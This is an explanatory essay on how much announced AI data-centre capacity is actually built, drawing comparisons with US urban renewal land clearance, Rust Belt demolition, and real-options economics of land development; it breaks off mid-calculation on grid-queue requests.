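# How much announced AI data-centre capacity gets built, and what Rust Belt land clearance can say about it

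## What counts as announced, under construction and built

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) hold thousands of specialised chips, and the industry measures their size by the power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site's announced capacity is the power its developer says it will eventually use. Forecasts of AI computing power often start by adding up these figures.

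A headline figure in gigawatts does not show how much capacity will run, or when, so a forecaster cannot use it alone to predict capacity in a particular year. According to the property firm CBRE's review of late 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank have expanded their Stargate project to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that Stargate's campus at Abilene, Texas, could supply its computers with 824 MW in November 2026. Stargate has other sites and its backers spread the investment over three years, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of failure.

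Under urban renewal, a federal programme that began in 1949, American cities bought and cleared land for resale to developers. Some of that land, in the old industrial cities of the Rust Belt and elsewhere, then stood empty for decades. Data-centre developers do something that looks similar when they secure land and announce a gigawatt of capacity before finding a user, financing or power, so the history of urban renewal might hold a warning about their projects.

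### Who announces

Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run computing at very large scale, build data centres for themselves and also rent space from others. Independent developers build data centres to lease out, a business called colocation. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* describes how this usually works: the developer sets up a company for the one project, buys the land through it, finances the purchase and construction, and leases the facility to one or more tenants. CommercialSearch's *Data Center Expansions Push the Sector Into New Territory* reports the property broker JLL's count of 39 GW of active capacity in North America, with roughly half leased by tenants and the rest owned by hyperscalers.

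Land developers stop earlier. They sell or lease "powered land", a site with a grid connection or the prospect of one, and leave construction to the customer. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, name Lancium and Cloverleaf as successful firms in this trade. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data-centre forecast and so has an interest in finding other forecasts wrong. On a smaller scale, Wicks, in *Data Center Development*, describes a broker who checks a parcel for power, takes an option on it, and offers it to data-centre companies.

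The same number of megawatts can therefore represent very different levels of commitment. A hyperscaler is its own user, while an independent developer has to find one and a land developer has to find someone to build. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for developers, hyperscalers and AI partners. The project was speculative, meaning that it was announced before a user, financing and power were secured. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes 52 of the 100 largest US projects to newcomers that have never built a data centre, and those 52 total 87 GW. BloombergNEF sees this as a higher risk of poor execution, which may or may not lead to cancellations. Its pipeline of projects not yet operating now includes over 70 of a gigawatt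 each, according to remarks by one of its analysts reported in Utility Dive.

### A 500 MW campus, from land to full load

Suppose an independent developer plans a 500 MW campus. The stages partly overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their lengths. Some of the figures are rules of thumb.

The developer first needs site control, which means owning the land or holding a lease, option or purchase agreement that gives the right to use it. Checking power, fibre, flood risk and zoning takes two to six months, according to LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm and so only a rough guide. A developer can issue a press release at this point, and new entrants commonly do.

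The grid request usually takes longest. The developer asks the utility for 500 MW and joins the large-load queue, the list of big electricity users that want a connection. The utility then studies the load, plans upgrades to its transmission lines, buys equipment and builds a substation. The industry calls the whole wait "time to power". It runs from the first request to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* cites a JLL figure of four years for the national average, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

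LVI estimates that permits take three to nine months, sometimes more. Roughly half of the respondents to Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) named energy supply as the greatest obstacle to development, yet projects most commonly broke down over regulation and permitting. The two problems often overlap, since a developer who avoids the grid by burning gas on site needs an air permit for the generators. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure faced delays over such permits in New Mexico. State regulators received applications for two gas-fired plants on 17 November 2025 and aimed to finish their review by 22 April 2026. A month before that date, they postponed the target to July and ordered a public hearing, citing some 7,155 comments. Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied for fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. The pipeline that would bring the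 gas then became subject to a full federal review.

Meanwhile, the developer can look for a tenant and financing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, so the finished campus would cost about $15 billion. Computers and networks make up about two thirds of that, so if the tenant buys them, the developer's cost is nearer $5 billion. Tenants sign well ahead, and most of those now taking space are contracting for delivery in 2028, according to the JLL midyear report covered in Building Design+Construction's *Data center demand likely to be strong through at least 2028*.

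Developers have to order equipment long before the building is ready for it. Most critical electrical items take over a year to arrive, and Knuhtsen and colleagues cite quotes of three to five years for one small component that a large transformer cannot ship without. Several big manufacturers have no free slots on their main lines for three or four years, so buyers pay in advance to hold a place, which a developer without capital cannot do even if it has announced a campus.

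Construction is the quicker part. According to Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction*, a typical 50 MW facility takes about 18 months from groundbreaking to energising, when it has a live connection and permission to draw power. A campus ten times the size need not take much longer. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite study of 138 projects due to open in 2025, found that large campuses often finished at least as fast as smaller facilities. For the biggest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt, based partly on projected dates. The imaginary campus might energise its first building after a year and a half and its last a year or two later.

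Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre for interior work, racks and networking, and sets a later date if images show no cooling or power equipment. It also assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. Its entry for Abilene on 24 March 2026 lists two buildings in operation and two more that looked complete but were probably still ramping up, since fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Average consumption at a fully built campus is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

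Knuhtsen and colleagues report that more than four years can pass between land purchase and delivery. BloombergNEF gives longer times, 5.3 years for hyperscalers and 8.4 for other developers. Hyperscalers spend 3 years on work before construction and 2.3 on building, while other developers spend 5.7 and 2.7. Almost all of the difference therefore arises before construction starts. SynMax found that building times fell by five months in 2025, but that helps only projects that reach construction. At BloombergNEF's pace, an independent developer who began work on 500 MW today would finish around 2035.

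### What the megawatts measure

The power that a campus takes in also runs its cooling and lighting. Epoch AI therefore separates the power available to the computers, which it calls IT power, from the power of the whole site, and converts one into the other with a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

site power = IT power × peak PUE

The default ratio of site power to IT power is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others. At 1.4, the imaginary developer's 500 MW leaves about 357 MW for the computers if it refers to the whole site, and requires a 700 MW site if it refers to the computers alone. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1.15 GW for the site at the ratio in Epoch AI's March entry, so whether the campus exceeds a gigawatt depends on the measure. Across the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, the totals are 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of site power. These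 figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 80% as the share of its IT power estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, an error as large as the conversion itself.

Confusing a phase with the whole campus causes bigger mistakes. In February 2025 Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus at San Marcos, Texas, with 50 MW to open in the third quarter of 2026, later moved to the fourth. It broke ground on the 50 MW in November 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that some public estimates nevertheless have the site delivering all 1.2 GW by 2026. A forecaster who relied on them would count 24 times as much capacity as delayed as was due in that phase. If the 500 MW campus opens on schedule with a 100 MW phase, its computers get about 71 MW and use something like 50 MW on average, a tenth of the announced capacity.

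Capacity can also be under contract before it is built or running. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (JLL, 2026) reports that the market "absorbed" 25 GW in the first half of 2026. JLL's earlier count of all active capacity was 39 GW, so the 25 GW can hardly all be newly running computers. It must include leases on space that does not exist yet. JLL also cites 99% occupancy as evidence against a bubble. Wealthy tenants with signed leases do make cancellation less likely, but occupancy measures the capacity that tenants have agreed to pay for, whether or not it is running.

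JLL counts 66 GW as under construction in North America, while CBRE (2026) counts 7,481 MW, about a ninth as much, across eight primary markets. Trackers also have to decide when construction begins. Epoch AI dates it from the first visible land clearing or building work, so a graded field with nothing on it counts as under construction. Some companies call a site "operational" from the day it draws power, and others from the day its computing clusters come online.

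People forecasting computing power ultimately need to know about chips, which are commonly measured in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by taking the theoretical peak of all its chips, in 8-bit operations per second, and dividing it by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. Sites rank differently on this scale than they do by power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana has more IT power than Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but fewer H100 equivalents (818,000 against 1,112,000). At those two sites' ratios, 357 MW would hold anything from about 280,000 to 420,000 H100 equivalents. For most sites, though, Epoch AI infers the chips from the power and from what the owner was buying at the time, so the chip count is not an independent check on the power figure, and any error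 in the power figure carries over into the chip count.

### Cancelled, late, smaller or idle

The widely repeated but disputed claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 will be delayed or cancelled combines slippage, meaning delivery later than the announced date, with capacity that will never be delivered. The distinction hardly matters for a 2027 forecast but matters a great deal for a 2032 one. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expect a wave of delays in 2025–2026 and a faster pace of cancellations into 2027, according to The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*.

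Cancellations are hard to identify. Energy Abundance presented Data City as a 5 GW campus that would open 300 MW in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since and no physical progress in satellite images. Classifying it as cancelled or very late is a guess. A formal withdrawal can also mislead, because the demand may remain: developers increasingly pull a proposal before a hostile vote, then refile a changed design or move to a friendlier county.

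A project can run late and still get built. In March 2025 DataOne, which was building a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Some suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical work took far longer than the shell. By mid-December, about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW had power. The 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, and ten or eleven months is still very fast for the industry. Forecasts for the New Mexico campus vary more. Oracle told investors in June 2026 to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, Epoch AI projects completion in 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. The 2029 date is hard to dismiss because it is based on the pipeline filings, but Epoch AI's projection is several months newer.

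For years, a campus that will end up smaller than planned looks the same as one that is late. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has so far been delayed but not reduced. Microsoft paused its second phase in January 2025, and an observer could have concluded that the phase would never be built. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the whole site would operate by September 2027. A year later it had moved the date to the second quarter of 2028 and ranked Fairwater, at 2,263 MW of IT power, as the largest campus in its data by planned size.

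Capacity can also be built and sit idle. *The gigawatt bubble*, by the consulting firm Strategy&, recalls the optical fibre that companies laid far ahead of demand during the dot-com boom. JLL's 1% vacancy rate is evidence against a similar glut now, but a finished building can also lack chips. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) says that memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027–28, which would leave powered halls waiting for hardware. BloombergNEF expects the opposite problem by 2033, when chip shipments would require 63 GW more US capacity than can be built under energy constraints. A forecaster would overstate usable computing power by counting energised megawatts in the first case, or chips sold in the second.

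## How land cleared for redevelopment stayed empty

A developer who announces a data-centre campus without a tenant has usually spent money on little more than land and studies. A city in the urban renewal programme could go much further before anyone had agreed to build. It could buy out the owners, move the residents and knock down the neighbourhood, largely with borrowed and federal money.

### From a finding of blight to a sale

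Title I of the Housing Act of 1949 funded the projects, but cities ran them. *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* (Collins and Shester, 2011) describes the usual order. The state first passed a law allowing cities to create local agencies with the power of eminent domain, meaning compulsory purchase with compensation. The local agency chose an area it considered blighted, held public hearings and asked the city council for approval. It then asked the federal housing agency, later the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), for permission to plan in detail. The plan covered future land uses, streets and utilities, help for people who would be displaced, and costs. Once federal officials approved the plan, the local agency could buy the land, demolish the buildings and sell the cleared parcels, mostly to private developers.

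Most courts rejected opponents' argument that a city had no right to take one person's property and sell it to another, according to *Urban Renewal Realistically Reappraised*, a defence of the programme by Groberg, an official of the redevelopment agencies' national association. They treated the removal of the slum as the public purpose and the later sale as incidental. Courts did expect an official plan, but by their reasoning a project had served its main legal purpose once the slum was gone, whatever happened to the land afterwards.

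Cleared land usually sold for less than it had cost, and the federal subsidy covered most of the loss:

net project cost = cost of buying and clearing the land − income from selling it

The federal grant paid two thirds of a project's net cost, or three quarters in some places. Suppose a city spends $9 million on a site and sells it for $3 million. The net cost is $6 million, of which the federal government pays $4 million and the city $2 million. If the land brings in nothing, the net cost is $9 million and the city pays $3 million, so losing the $3 million sale costs the city only $1 million more. The city could also pay its share in kind, with donated land, demolition work or public facilities, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Affairs' *Progress Report on Federal Housing Programs* (1967).

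Temporary loans covered the land purchases and demolition. By the mid-1960s private lenders held about 90% of these loans, with federal backing. A bank usually wants to know who will rent an office block before financing it, but lenders to renewal agencies could rely on the government to repay them. The process did not require a builder to commit before demolition began.

The buyer faced stricter terms. According to Groberg, a redeveloper had to pay fair value for the uses in the plan and stay with the project until it finished construction. This removed much of the land's option value, the value of being able to build later without being obliged to. Speculators therefore had little reason to buy, so unsold land stayed with the city, which earned no property tax on it.

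### Demolition first, buyer later

Practitioners knew that cleared land might stay empty. Brownfield's *The Disposition Problem in Urban Renewal* argued that agencies had to keep new projects in balance with land sales, because everything before the sale was "of dubious public benefit unless it is followed by redevelopment". But political incentives favoured clearance. New Haven, Connecticut, won more federal renewal money per resident than any other city, and in 1958 *Life* magazine photographed its mayor, Richard Lee, at the controls of a wrecking ball and in front of cleared land. An interview in CityLab (2017) describes a "real rush to clear", whether or not developers were lined up, because people regarded the removal of old buildings as progress in itself.

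A developer who wants a large site in an old city has to deal with dozens of owners, any of whom can hold out for a higher price. Compulsory purchase solved that problem, but assembling the land made no difference if nobody wanted to build there at a price that covered the cost.

In the early 1950s Detroit cleared its Gratiot site, about 129 acres in a Black neighbourhood east of downtown. No builder took the land for several years, and Detroiters called it Ragweed Acres. The developer Herbert Greenwald eventually took it on with the architect Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, and in 1958 the first apartment building opened in what became Lafayette Park, now a National Historic Landmark. The site still had no new housing in 1955, but it would have been a mistake to conclude then that the project had failed.

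St. Louis cleared land on a larger scale. In 1959 it began to demolish Mill Creek Valley, a neighbourhood of about 450 acres where about 20,000 people lived, nearly all of them Black. So much of it was empty in the early 1960s that people called it Hiroshima Flats. Highways, industry, housing and a university campus later filled much of the land, piece by piece.

In Washington, the delays continued even after the city had chosen a developer. The redevelopment agency set out to buy property along 14th Street after the riots of 1968, and took two years to acquire most of the damaged buildings. By July 1974 it had bought or was buying 462 of the 545 properties on its list, at a cost of $22.5 million. It had advertised one project in May 1973 and selected a developer, but construction had not begun. Part of the delay arose because HUD had suspended the federal programmes that financed new housing.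 Construction costs were also rising fast, and developers hesitated to risk their money. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported on the area in *Slow Work Progress in the District of Columbia's 14th Street Urban Renewal Area* (1976).

San Antonio, Texas, planned from the start to use its land for HemisFair, a world's fair due to open in April 1968. Three years before the opening, about 1,600 people lived on the site. According to HUD's *3rd Annual Report 1967*, a $16.4 million federal grant helped pay for the purchase and clearance, and investment in the fair came to $156 million, including over $64 million for buildings and improvements that would be permanent. HUD was advertising its own success, and its claim that all the former residents moved to better housing deserves some doubt. Still, the fair gave the city a user for the land and a deadline, which neither Gratiot nor Mill Creek Valley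 had. Having a named user does not guarantee that a site will be developed as planned, as the Foxconn site in Wisconsin later showed.

Detroit also eventually found buyers. Its housing commission reported selling more renewal land for construction in 1968 than it bought for clearance. Two of the largest sales were 5 acres to the *Detroit News* for $1,196,000 and 11 acres to the health insurer Blue Cross-Blue Shield for $1,203,000 (HUD, 1969). Both buyers were established organisations that could occupy what they built.

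### Acres acquired, sold and built on

The best national figures come from HUD's report for the end of 1967, eighteen years into the programme. By then HUD had approved 1,947 projects. Agencies were still planning 572 of them, were carrying out 1,037 and had completed 338. "Completed" is a weak measure of how much had been built, and Groberg calls it a matter of federal bookkeeping. The acreage figures, which cover the 1,375 projects past the planning stage, are more useful.

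| Land at the end of 1967 | Acres | Share of land acquired or to be acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired or to be acquired | 51,934 | 100% |
| Committed to redevelopers | 23,925 | 46% |
| Redeveloper selected but not committed | 2,347 | 5% |
| Under construction | 3,981 | 8% |
| Redevelopment complete | 13,295 | 26% |

The realisation rate, meaning the share of acres acquired or to be acquired on which redevelopment was finished, was therefore about 26%. The other 74% was not all vacant, since some of it was under construction and some still had its old buildings and residents because the agency had not bought it yet. HUD published no count of bare land in this report.

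The total also includes land for streets, which redevelopers would not buy. Collins and Shester report that in mid-1966 agencies intended to use 27% of their proposed clearance areas for streets and other rights-of-way. If the same share applied to HUD's 51,934 acres, about 38,000 acres were for other uses. Redevelopers had committed to about 63% of those acres and finished work on about 35%, assuming that the finished acres exclude streets. By this rough estimate, no redeveloper had been selected for 49% of the land if streets are counted, or 31% if they are not.

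Redevelopers finished redeveloping 2,392 acres during 1967. At that pace, they would have needed another ten years to finish the rest excluding streets, or sixteen years including them. The land acquired or to be acquired grew by 9%, or about 4,300 acres, while the land committed to redevelopers grew by only about 3,100 acres. In 1967 the programme was still moving away from the balance between starts and sales that Brownfield had asked for.

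According to Collins and Shester, a typical project took more than ten years to complete. Congress stopped new approvals after 1 January 1975 but let cities finish projects already under contract. The programme's fund was still active when GAO examined its accounts for September 1979, and HUD was still trying to close it out.

### The argument over *The Federal Bulldozer*

Martin Anderson made the best-known case against urban renewal in *The Federal Bulldozer* (1964), a book about the programme's record up to 1962. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it. The Harvard Crimson's 1964 review, also titled *The Federal Bulldozer*, described the book as combining a statistical case against the programme with a much weaker claim that private enterprise could do everything the planners had failed to do, and faster. Smallwood (1965), in another review with the same title, quotes the *Journal of Housing*,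 which belonged to the association that employed Groberg, calling Anderson's work "essentially a useless book".

Anderson estimated that cities had destroyed $650–700 million of real estate while developers had started only about $400 million of private construction, and concluded that tax revenue must have fallen. Critics also cited his count of 126,000 low-rent homes demolished and 28,000 built. Groberg's main objection is that the tax estimate compared demolition in 485 projects with construction in only 191, because the rest had not yet reached construction. In a growing programme, demolition runs ahead of construction even if every project eventually succeeds.

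Groberg prefers official figures for 185 project areas where agencies had finished selling the land. The assessed value of these areas rose from $168 million to $694 million, even though about a quarter of the formerly taxable property had gone to public and other untaxed uses. This comparison errs in the opposite direction from Anderson's, which counted unfinished projects as losses. It leaves out areas with land still unsold, so it would have excluded a site like Gratiot in 1955.

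Later figures support Groberg on the pace of building and show that much of the rebuilding began just after Anderson stopped counting. Private commercial, industrial and institutional construction in renewal areas rose from $115 million in 1961 to nearly $1.1 billion by the end of 1964. Total construction, public and private, rose from about $3.3 billion at the end of 1964 to over $5.9 billion three years later, including work under way.

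The later figures are a weaker rebuttal to the complaint about housing. By mid-1966 agencies had cleared or planned to clear more than 400,000 homes, which forced over 300,000 families to move, just over half of them nonwhite. By the end of 1967 developers had completed 117,500 homes on renewal land, fewer than a third of the number marked for removal. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the first includes planned demolition. Cities also planned to use only about 35% of the land for housing.

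### Demolition without a plan

Much of the empty land in Rust Belt cities today was left by the demolition of abandoned houses, not by clearance for redevelopment. School of Cities' *Neighbourhood Abandonment in the American Rust Belt*, an essay by the Toronto geographer Jason Hackworth, describes how this typically happens. A house in Detroit may be worth $10,000 but be taxed $3,000 to $5,000 a year, because the city has assessed it too highly. The owner stops paying and eventually leaves. The city can take several years to take legal ownership, during which thieves strip out the wiring and pipes, and someone may set the house on fire. By then it is usually beyond repair, so the city demolishes it.

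Nobody promises a new building when a city demolishes a burnt-out house for safety, so a lot that stays empty afterwards is not a failed plan. Urban renewal agencies did have plans, and it makes sense to ask what share of them were carried out. Lots cleared for safety have no such realisation rate, and adding them to the renewal figures would exaggerate how often planned redevelopment failed.

City governments came to hope that demolition would do more than improve safety. In July 2016, celebrating Detroit's 10,000th demolition in two years, Mayor Mike Duggan said each one improved life for everybody else in the neighbourhood. Some officials also expected investors to return once the ruins were gone. Hackworth (2016) examined that expectation in *Demolition as urban policy in the American Rust Belt* by looking for places where cities had already tried demolition on a large scale. He found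 269 neighbourhoods (census tracts) in 49 cities that had lost more than half their housing since 1970. Together they had lost more homes, over a larger area, than urban renewal had removed, and their property markets had not recovered.

In a summary of the study, Hackworth compares these neighbourhoods with growing ones in selected Rust Belt cities in 1970 and 2010. House values went from 45 points below those in the growing neighbourhoods to 49 points below, and household incomes from 39 points below to 43. The gap in unemployment widened from 6 points to 14. The gaps in home ownership, rents and the share of adults without a high-school diploma narrowed. Hackworth concludes that the neighbourhoods had become more isolated, economically and socially, but no gap widened by more than ten points, his threshold for a significant change. The figures are better evidence that the neighbourhoods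 failed to recover than that they fell much further behind.

Building costs explain much of why the land stayed empty. Hackworth gives the example of an investor who spends $150,000 on a new house in the neighbourhood where Duggan spoke, where the median home was worth $52,600. The investor would lose nearly $100,000 even if the land were free. Renovating a badly damaged house would seldom cost more than $50,000, so it can attract a buyer more easily than an empty lot. Without a subsidy, demolition may remove the only thing on the land worth investing in.

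This does not show that demolition caused the decline. Hackworth selected neighbourhoods that had lost most of their housing, so he was bound to find places in deep trouble, and he says abandonment usually came first. A causal test would compare them with similar neighbourhoods where cities left the abandoned houses standing, and those might have done worse. Hackworth also cites research from Cleveland, Ohio, finding that empty houses lower the value of nearby homes more than empty lots do. Demolition could therefore have helped the neighbours a little without bringing builders back.

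The underlying causes are also disputed. Common explanations are the loss of factory jobs, high city taxes and too much building in the suburbs. Hackworth replies that nearly every Rust Belt city had all of these, but only some have neighbourhoods like those on Detroit's east side. He finds that abandonment much more closely matches where Black migrants from the South had settled, and attributes it mainly to decades of discrimination by lenders, estate agents, white residents and state governments. His evidence is also a correlation, though a well-documented history supports it. The problem predates recent demolition campaigns and extends beyond the Rust Belt. Mallach (2021), in *Tackling Vacancy and Abandonment*, traces concern about vacant property back at least to 1970, when Baltimore's housing commissioner addressed the US Senate, and notes local activism well beyond the region.

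Private speculators played a small part in both urban renewal and the later demolitions. Under urban renewal, public agencies chose the sites, took the land and cleared it with public subsidies, and private developers mostly came in at the end, if at all. In the later demolitions, cities removed houses that private owners had abandoned. Both were public policies, carried out in places where demand for land was often weak.

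### Why cities could gain while sites stood empty

Collins and Shester judge urban renewal much more favourably than most of its historians do. They asked whether cities that received more renewal money were better off in 1980 than similar cities that received less. A simple comparison could mislead, because a city in decline might seek more money than a healthy one, and the programme would then seem to have caused a decline that had already begun.

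They deal with this by using the dates of the state enabling laws. Many states passed theirs in 1949, while Idaho, Utah and Wyoming waited until 1965, and all new funding ended in 1974. A city in a late state had fewer years in which to apply, for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. The calculation has two steps:

grants per resident = a + τ × years of eligibility + controls

outcome in 1980 = b + β × predicted grants per resident + controls

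The first step estimates how much of a city's funding came from the timing of its state's law. The second step uses only that part to estimate β, the effect of the programme. The controls include the outcome's 1950 value, the city's housing, population and economy that year, and its region.

Across 458 cities, each extra year of eligibility brought about $10 more in grants per 1950 resident, and the median city received $122 per resident. An extra $100 per resident raised median family income in 1980 by 2.4% and median property value by 6.9%. It also raised population and the number of homes by 9 to 11%, although these estimates were notably smaller when the researchers relied on court rulings that had delayed the programme in three southern states. The estimated effects on employment and poverty were favourable but too imprecise to rely on.

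Collins and Shester found no sign in the schooling and racial make-up of each city's population that cities had raised their averages by driving poor people out. They also tested whether states with early laws had simply grown faster, in which case rural counties in those states should have done better too. They found no such difference in a sample of about 1,500 rural counties.

The study is weaker evidence for the Rust Belt than for the country as a whole, because nearly all the industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest passed their laws within a year or two of the federal Act, leaving little difference in timing to measure. The precision of the national result comes largely from other regions. When Collins and Shester restricted the sample to the Northeast and Midwest, the estimated effects of eligibility were about as large as in the whole country, but the margins of error were too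 wide to rule out zero.

Collins and Shester's findings are compatible with the record of empty land because a city can gain from the land it rebuilds while other land stays empty. HUD's acreage describes individual sites, whereas Collins and Shester describe whole cities, which also received money for planning, repairs and the enforcement of building codes. In Groberg's 185 areas, assessed value roughly quadrupled. If a city rebuilt only a third of a cleared district to that standard and left the rest empty and worthless, the district would still be worth nearly 40% more than before. This example is generous, since Groberg's areas had all found buyers.

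Collins and Shester found no effect on property values by 1960 but a strong one by 1970, which might be expected if most of the rebuilding came late. The neighbourhoods Hackworth studied lost their housing mainly through later demolitions without a plan, which Collins and Shester's study of renewal grants was not designed to measure.

The effects were weak at county level, so city centres may have drawn some of their growth from the surrounding area. The study also does not compare the benefits with the programme's costs, and the losses of the families who had to move would not appear in a city's property values. It compares cities that had more renewal money with cities that had less, and does not measure how much of the promised construction was built, or when. Judging whether a particular building will be open by a given year therefore requires the earlier evidence on acreage and decade-long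 delays.

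## Why owners announce projects, hold land and wait

Much of the land that American cities cleared stayed empty because nobody would pay enough to build on it. But owners also leave land empty where demand is strong. In the 1980s, west Los Angeles had some of the country's most expensive land but still had vacant lots. The University of California kept a car park in an area where land had sold for more than $100 a square foot. In *Urban Land Prices Under Uncertainty*, Titman (1985) argued that private investors who presumably wanted to maximise their wealth left such land idle because a lot can be worth more as the site of a future building than of any building the owner could put up today.

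### The value of waiting

Owning vacant land is like holding a financial option. The owner can pay to construct a building later but does not have to, and building today uses up that option.

Suppose a building costs 100 to construct, whether this year or next. It would be worth 110 if it were finished today, and next year it will be worth either 140 or 80, with equal odds. For simplicity, assume there is no interest or rent.

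building now = 110 − 100 = 10

waiting = ½ × (140 − 100) + ½ × 0 = 20

The payoff in the bad outcome is zero because an owner who has waited will not spend 100 on a building worth 80. The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding that loss, not from an expected rise in prices, since next year's average value is 110, the same as today's.

If next year's value will instead be 115 or 105, waiting is worth ½ × 15 + ½ × 5 = 10, the same as building now. The owner would build at either value, so waiting avoids no mistake, and any rent lost during the year makes building now the better choice. In the riskier case, building now is better only if the year's rent exceeds 10.

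Titman's own example is about how many flats to build. A lot can hold six flats, at a cost of $80,000 each, or nine, at $90,000 each. Flats sell for $100,000 today and will sell for either $120,000 or $90,000 next year. An owner who builds today does best with six flats, for a profit of $120,000. An owner who waits will build nine flats if prices rise, for a profit of $270,000, or six if they fall, for a profit of $60,000.

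Titman values these two outcomes without estimating their probabilities. A mix of flats and safe lending could pay the same as the land in each case, so the land must cost the same as the mix. With interest at 12% and annual rent of $8,000 a flat, a dollar received only if prices rise is worth about 42 cents today, and a dollar received only if they fall is worth about 48 cents. The vacant lot is then worth $141,071, which is $21,071 more than the profit from building now.

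Only part of that advantage comes from uncertainty. If the city allowed no more than six flats, waiting would still be worth $128,571, because a year's interest on the construction money ($57,600) exceeds a year's rent ($48,000). The other $12,500 comes from being free to build nine. When the owner already knows the size and will build whatever happens, only rent and interest matter. Titman concluded from this that a height limit could speed up construction, and that a government stimulus could slow it down if nobody knew how long it would last.

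Titman's argument needs adjusting for data centres because he assumed that enlarging a finished building would be too expensive, whereas a campus can grow one building at a time. Its developer can open 50 MW, collect rent on it and keep the option to build the rest, so the announced capacity is often closer to an upper limit than to a plan. Space is also so scarce that a developer who already has power, a tenant and financing would lose a lot of rent by waiting.

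Most stalled projects lack at least one of those things. Titman's landowner could build now but prefers to wait, while a developer in a grid queue may be unable to build for years. Option value therefore helps explain why such a developer took the site so early and keeps it, but it is a poor explanation for the delay.

### Why developers who have waited may all build at once

In Titman's model, the owner has no rivals. In practice, another developer may sign the tenants while the owner waits, which makes waiting less attractive. Researchers who examined 1,214 condominium developments in Vancouver from 1979 to 1998 found that developers delayed building when returns were more volatile. But risks specific to a project did not delay it when it had many potential competitors nearby.

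The economist Steven Grenadier modelled the contest between two owners in 1996. Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre (2004), in *Real Options and Strategic Competition*, set out the model step by step. Each developer owns an old building that brings in some rent. Each can demolish it and pay a fixed sum for a better one, but will earn nothing from the site during construction. The rent on a new building depends on demand and on how many new buildings there are:

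rent = X × D(Q)

X is the strength of demand, which rises and falls at random. D is lower when Q, the number of new buildings, is two than when it is one. A new building also makes the old ones obsolete, so an owner who has not rebuilt loses part of the old rent.

Grenadier solves the model backwards, starting with when the second developer would follow the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the second would follow at once if demand were 100 or more, and that the two together would do best to keep collecting their old rents until demand reached 130. If demand is now 115, both wait, because neither gains by going first. The other would start immediately, so the first would never have the only new building.

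Both developers build if demand rises to 130 or falls to 100. Below 100, the second developer would no longer follow at once, so whoever started first could expect to have the only new building in the market for a time. Each developer knows that the other can see this, and neither wants to be left with the obsolete building. Two owners who waited in a good market therefore start construction together in a worse one, although neither has misjudged anything. Grenadier calls this a recession-induced construction boom.

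The result depends on the strong assumptions that the two developers are identical and share correct expectations about demand. In *Overbuilding and Development Cascades Under Irrational Expectations*, Lv and Fan (2015) let one developer misjudge demand for the other's building, and found that this can also bring construction forward, delay it or produce a glut. Overbuilding alone therefore does not show whether the developers were rational.

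The quiet period before the rush also depends on owners having existing rents to lose. In a related model by Boyer and colleagues, firms that do not yet own anything have no income to protect, so they cannot tacitly agree to hold back and they race from the start. The newcomers behind about half of the largest US data-centre projects are in that position. Hyperscalers and established landlords are more like the two owners in Grenadier's model, who already collect rents. Both comparisons are inferences, because the models describe property and capacity in general, not data centres.

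In a later model by Grenadier, described in the same survey, developers learn from one another. When a developer starts an office building, it reveals some of what it knows, and others may follow even when their own information suggests they shouldn't build. An announced data centre could set off imitation in the same way, but it should persuade rivals less, because a press release costs far less than a foundation.

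### What a place in the queue is worth

A place in the large-load queue is also an option, because it gives a developer the prospect of power at a site with little obligation to build there until it signs a binding contract. Developers have reason to join early. The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* points out that queue position can determine who connects first, so a company that waits until it has financing may end up behind a rival that filed a speculative request two years earlier. The fear of coming second leads developers in Grenadier's model to build, but in a queue they only have to file a request, which costs almost nothing compared with building.

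Suppose that a grid connection would add $20 million to the value of a site, and that a request costs $100,000, which the developer never gets back. If p is the chance of success, filing pays when

p × $20 million > $100,000, or p > 0.5%

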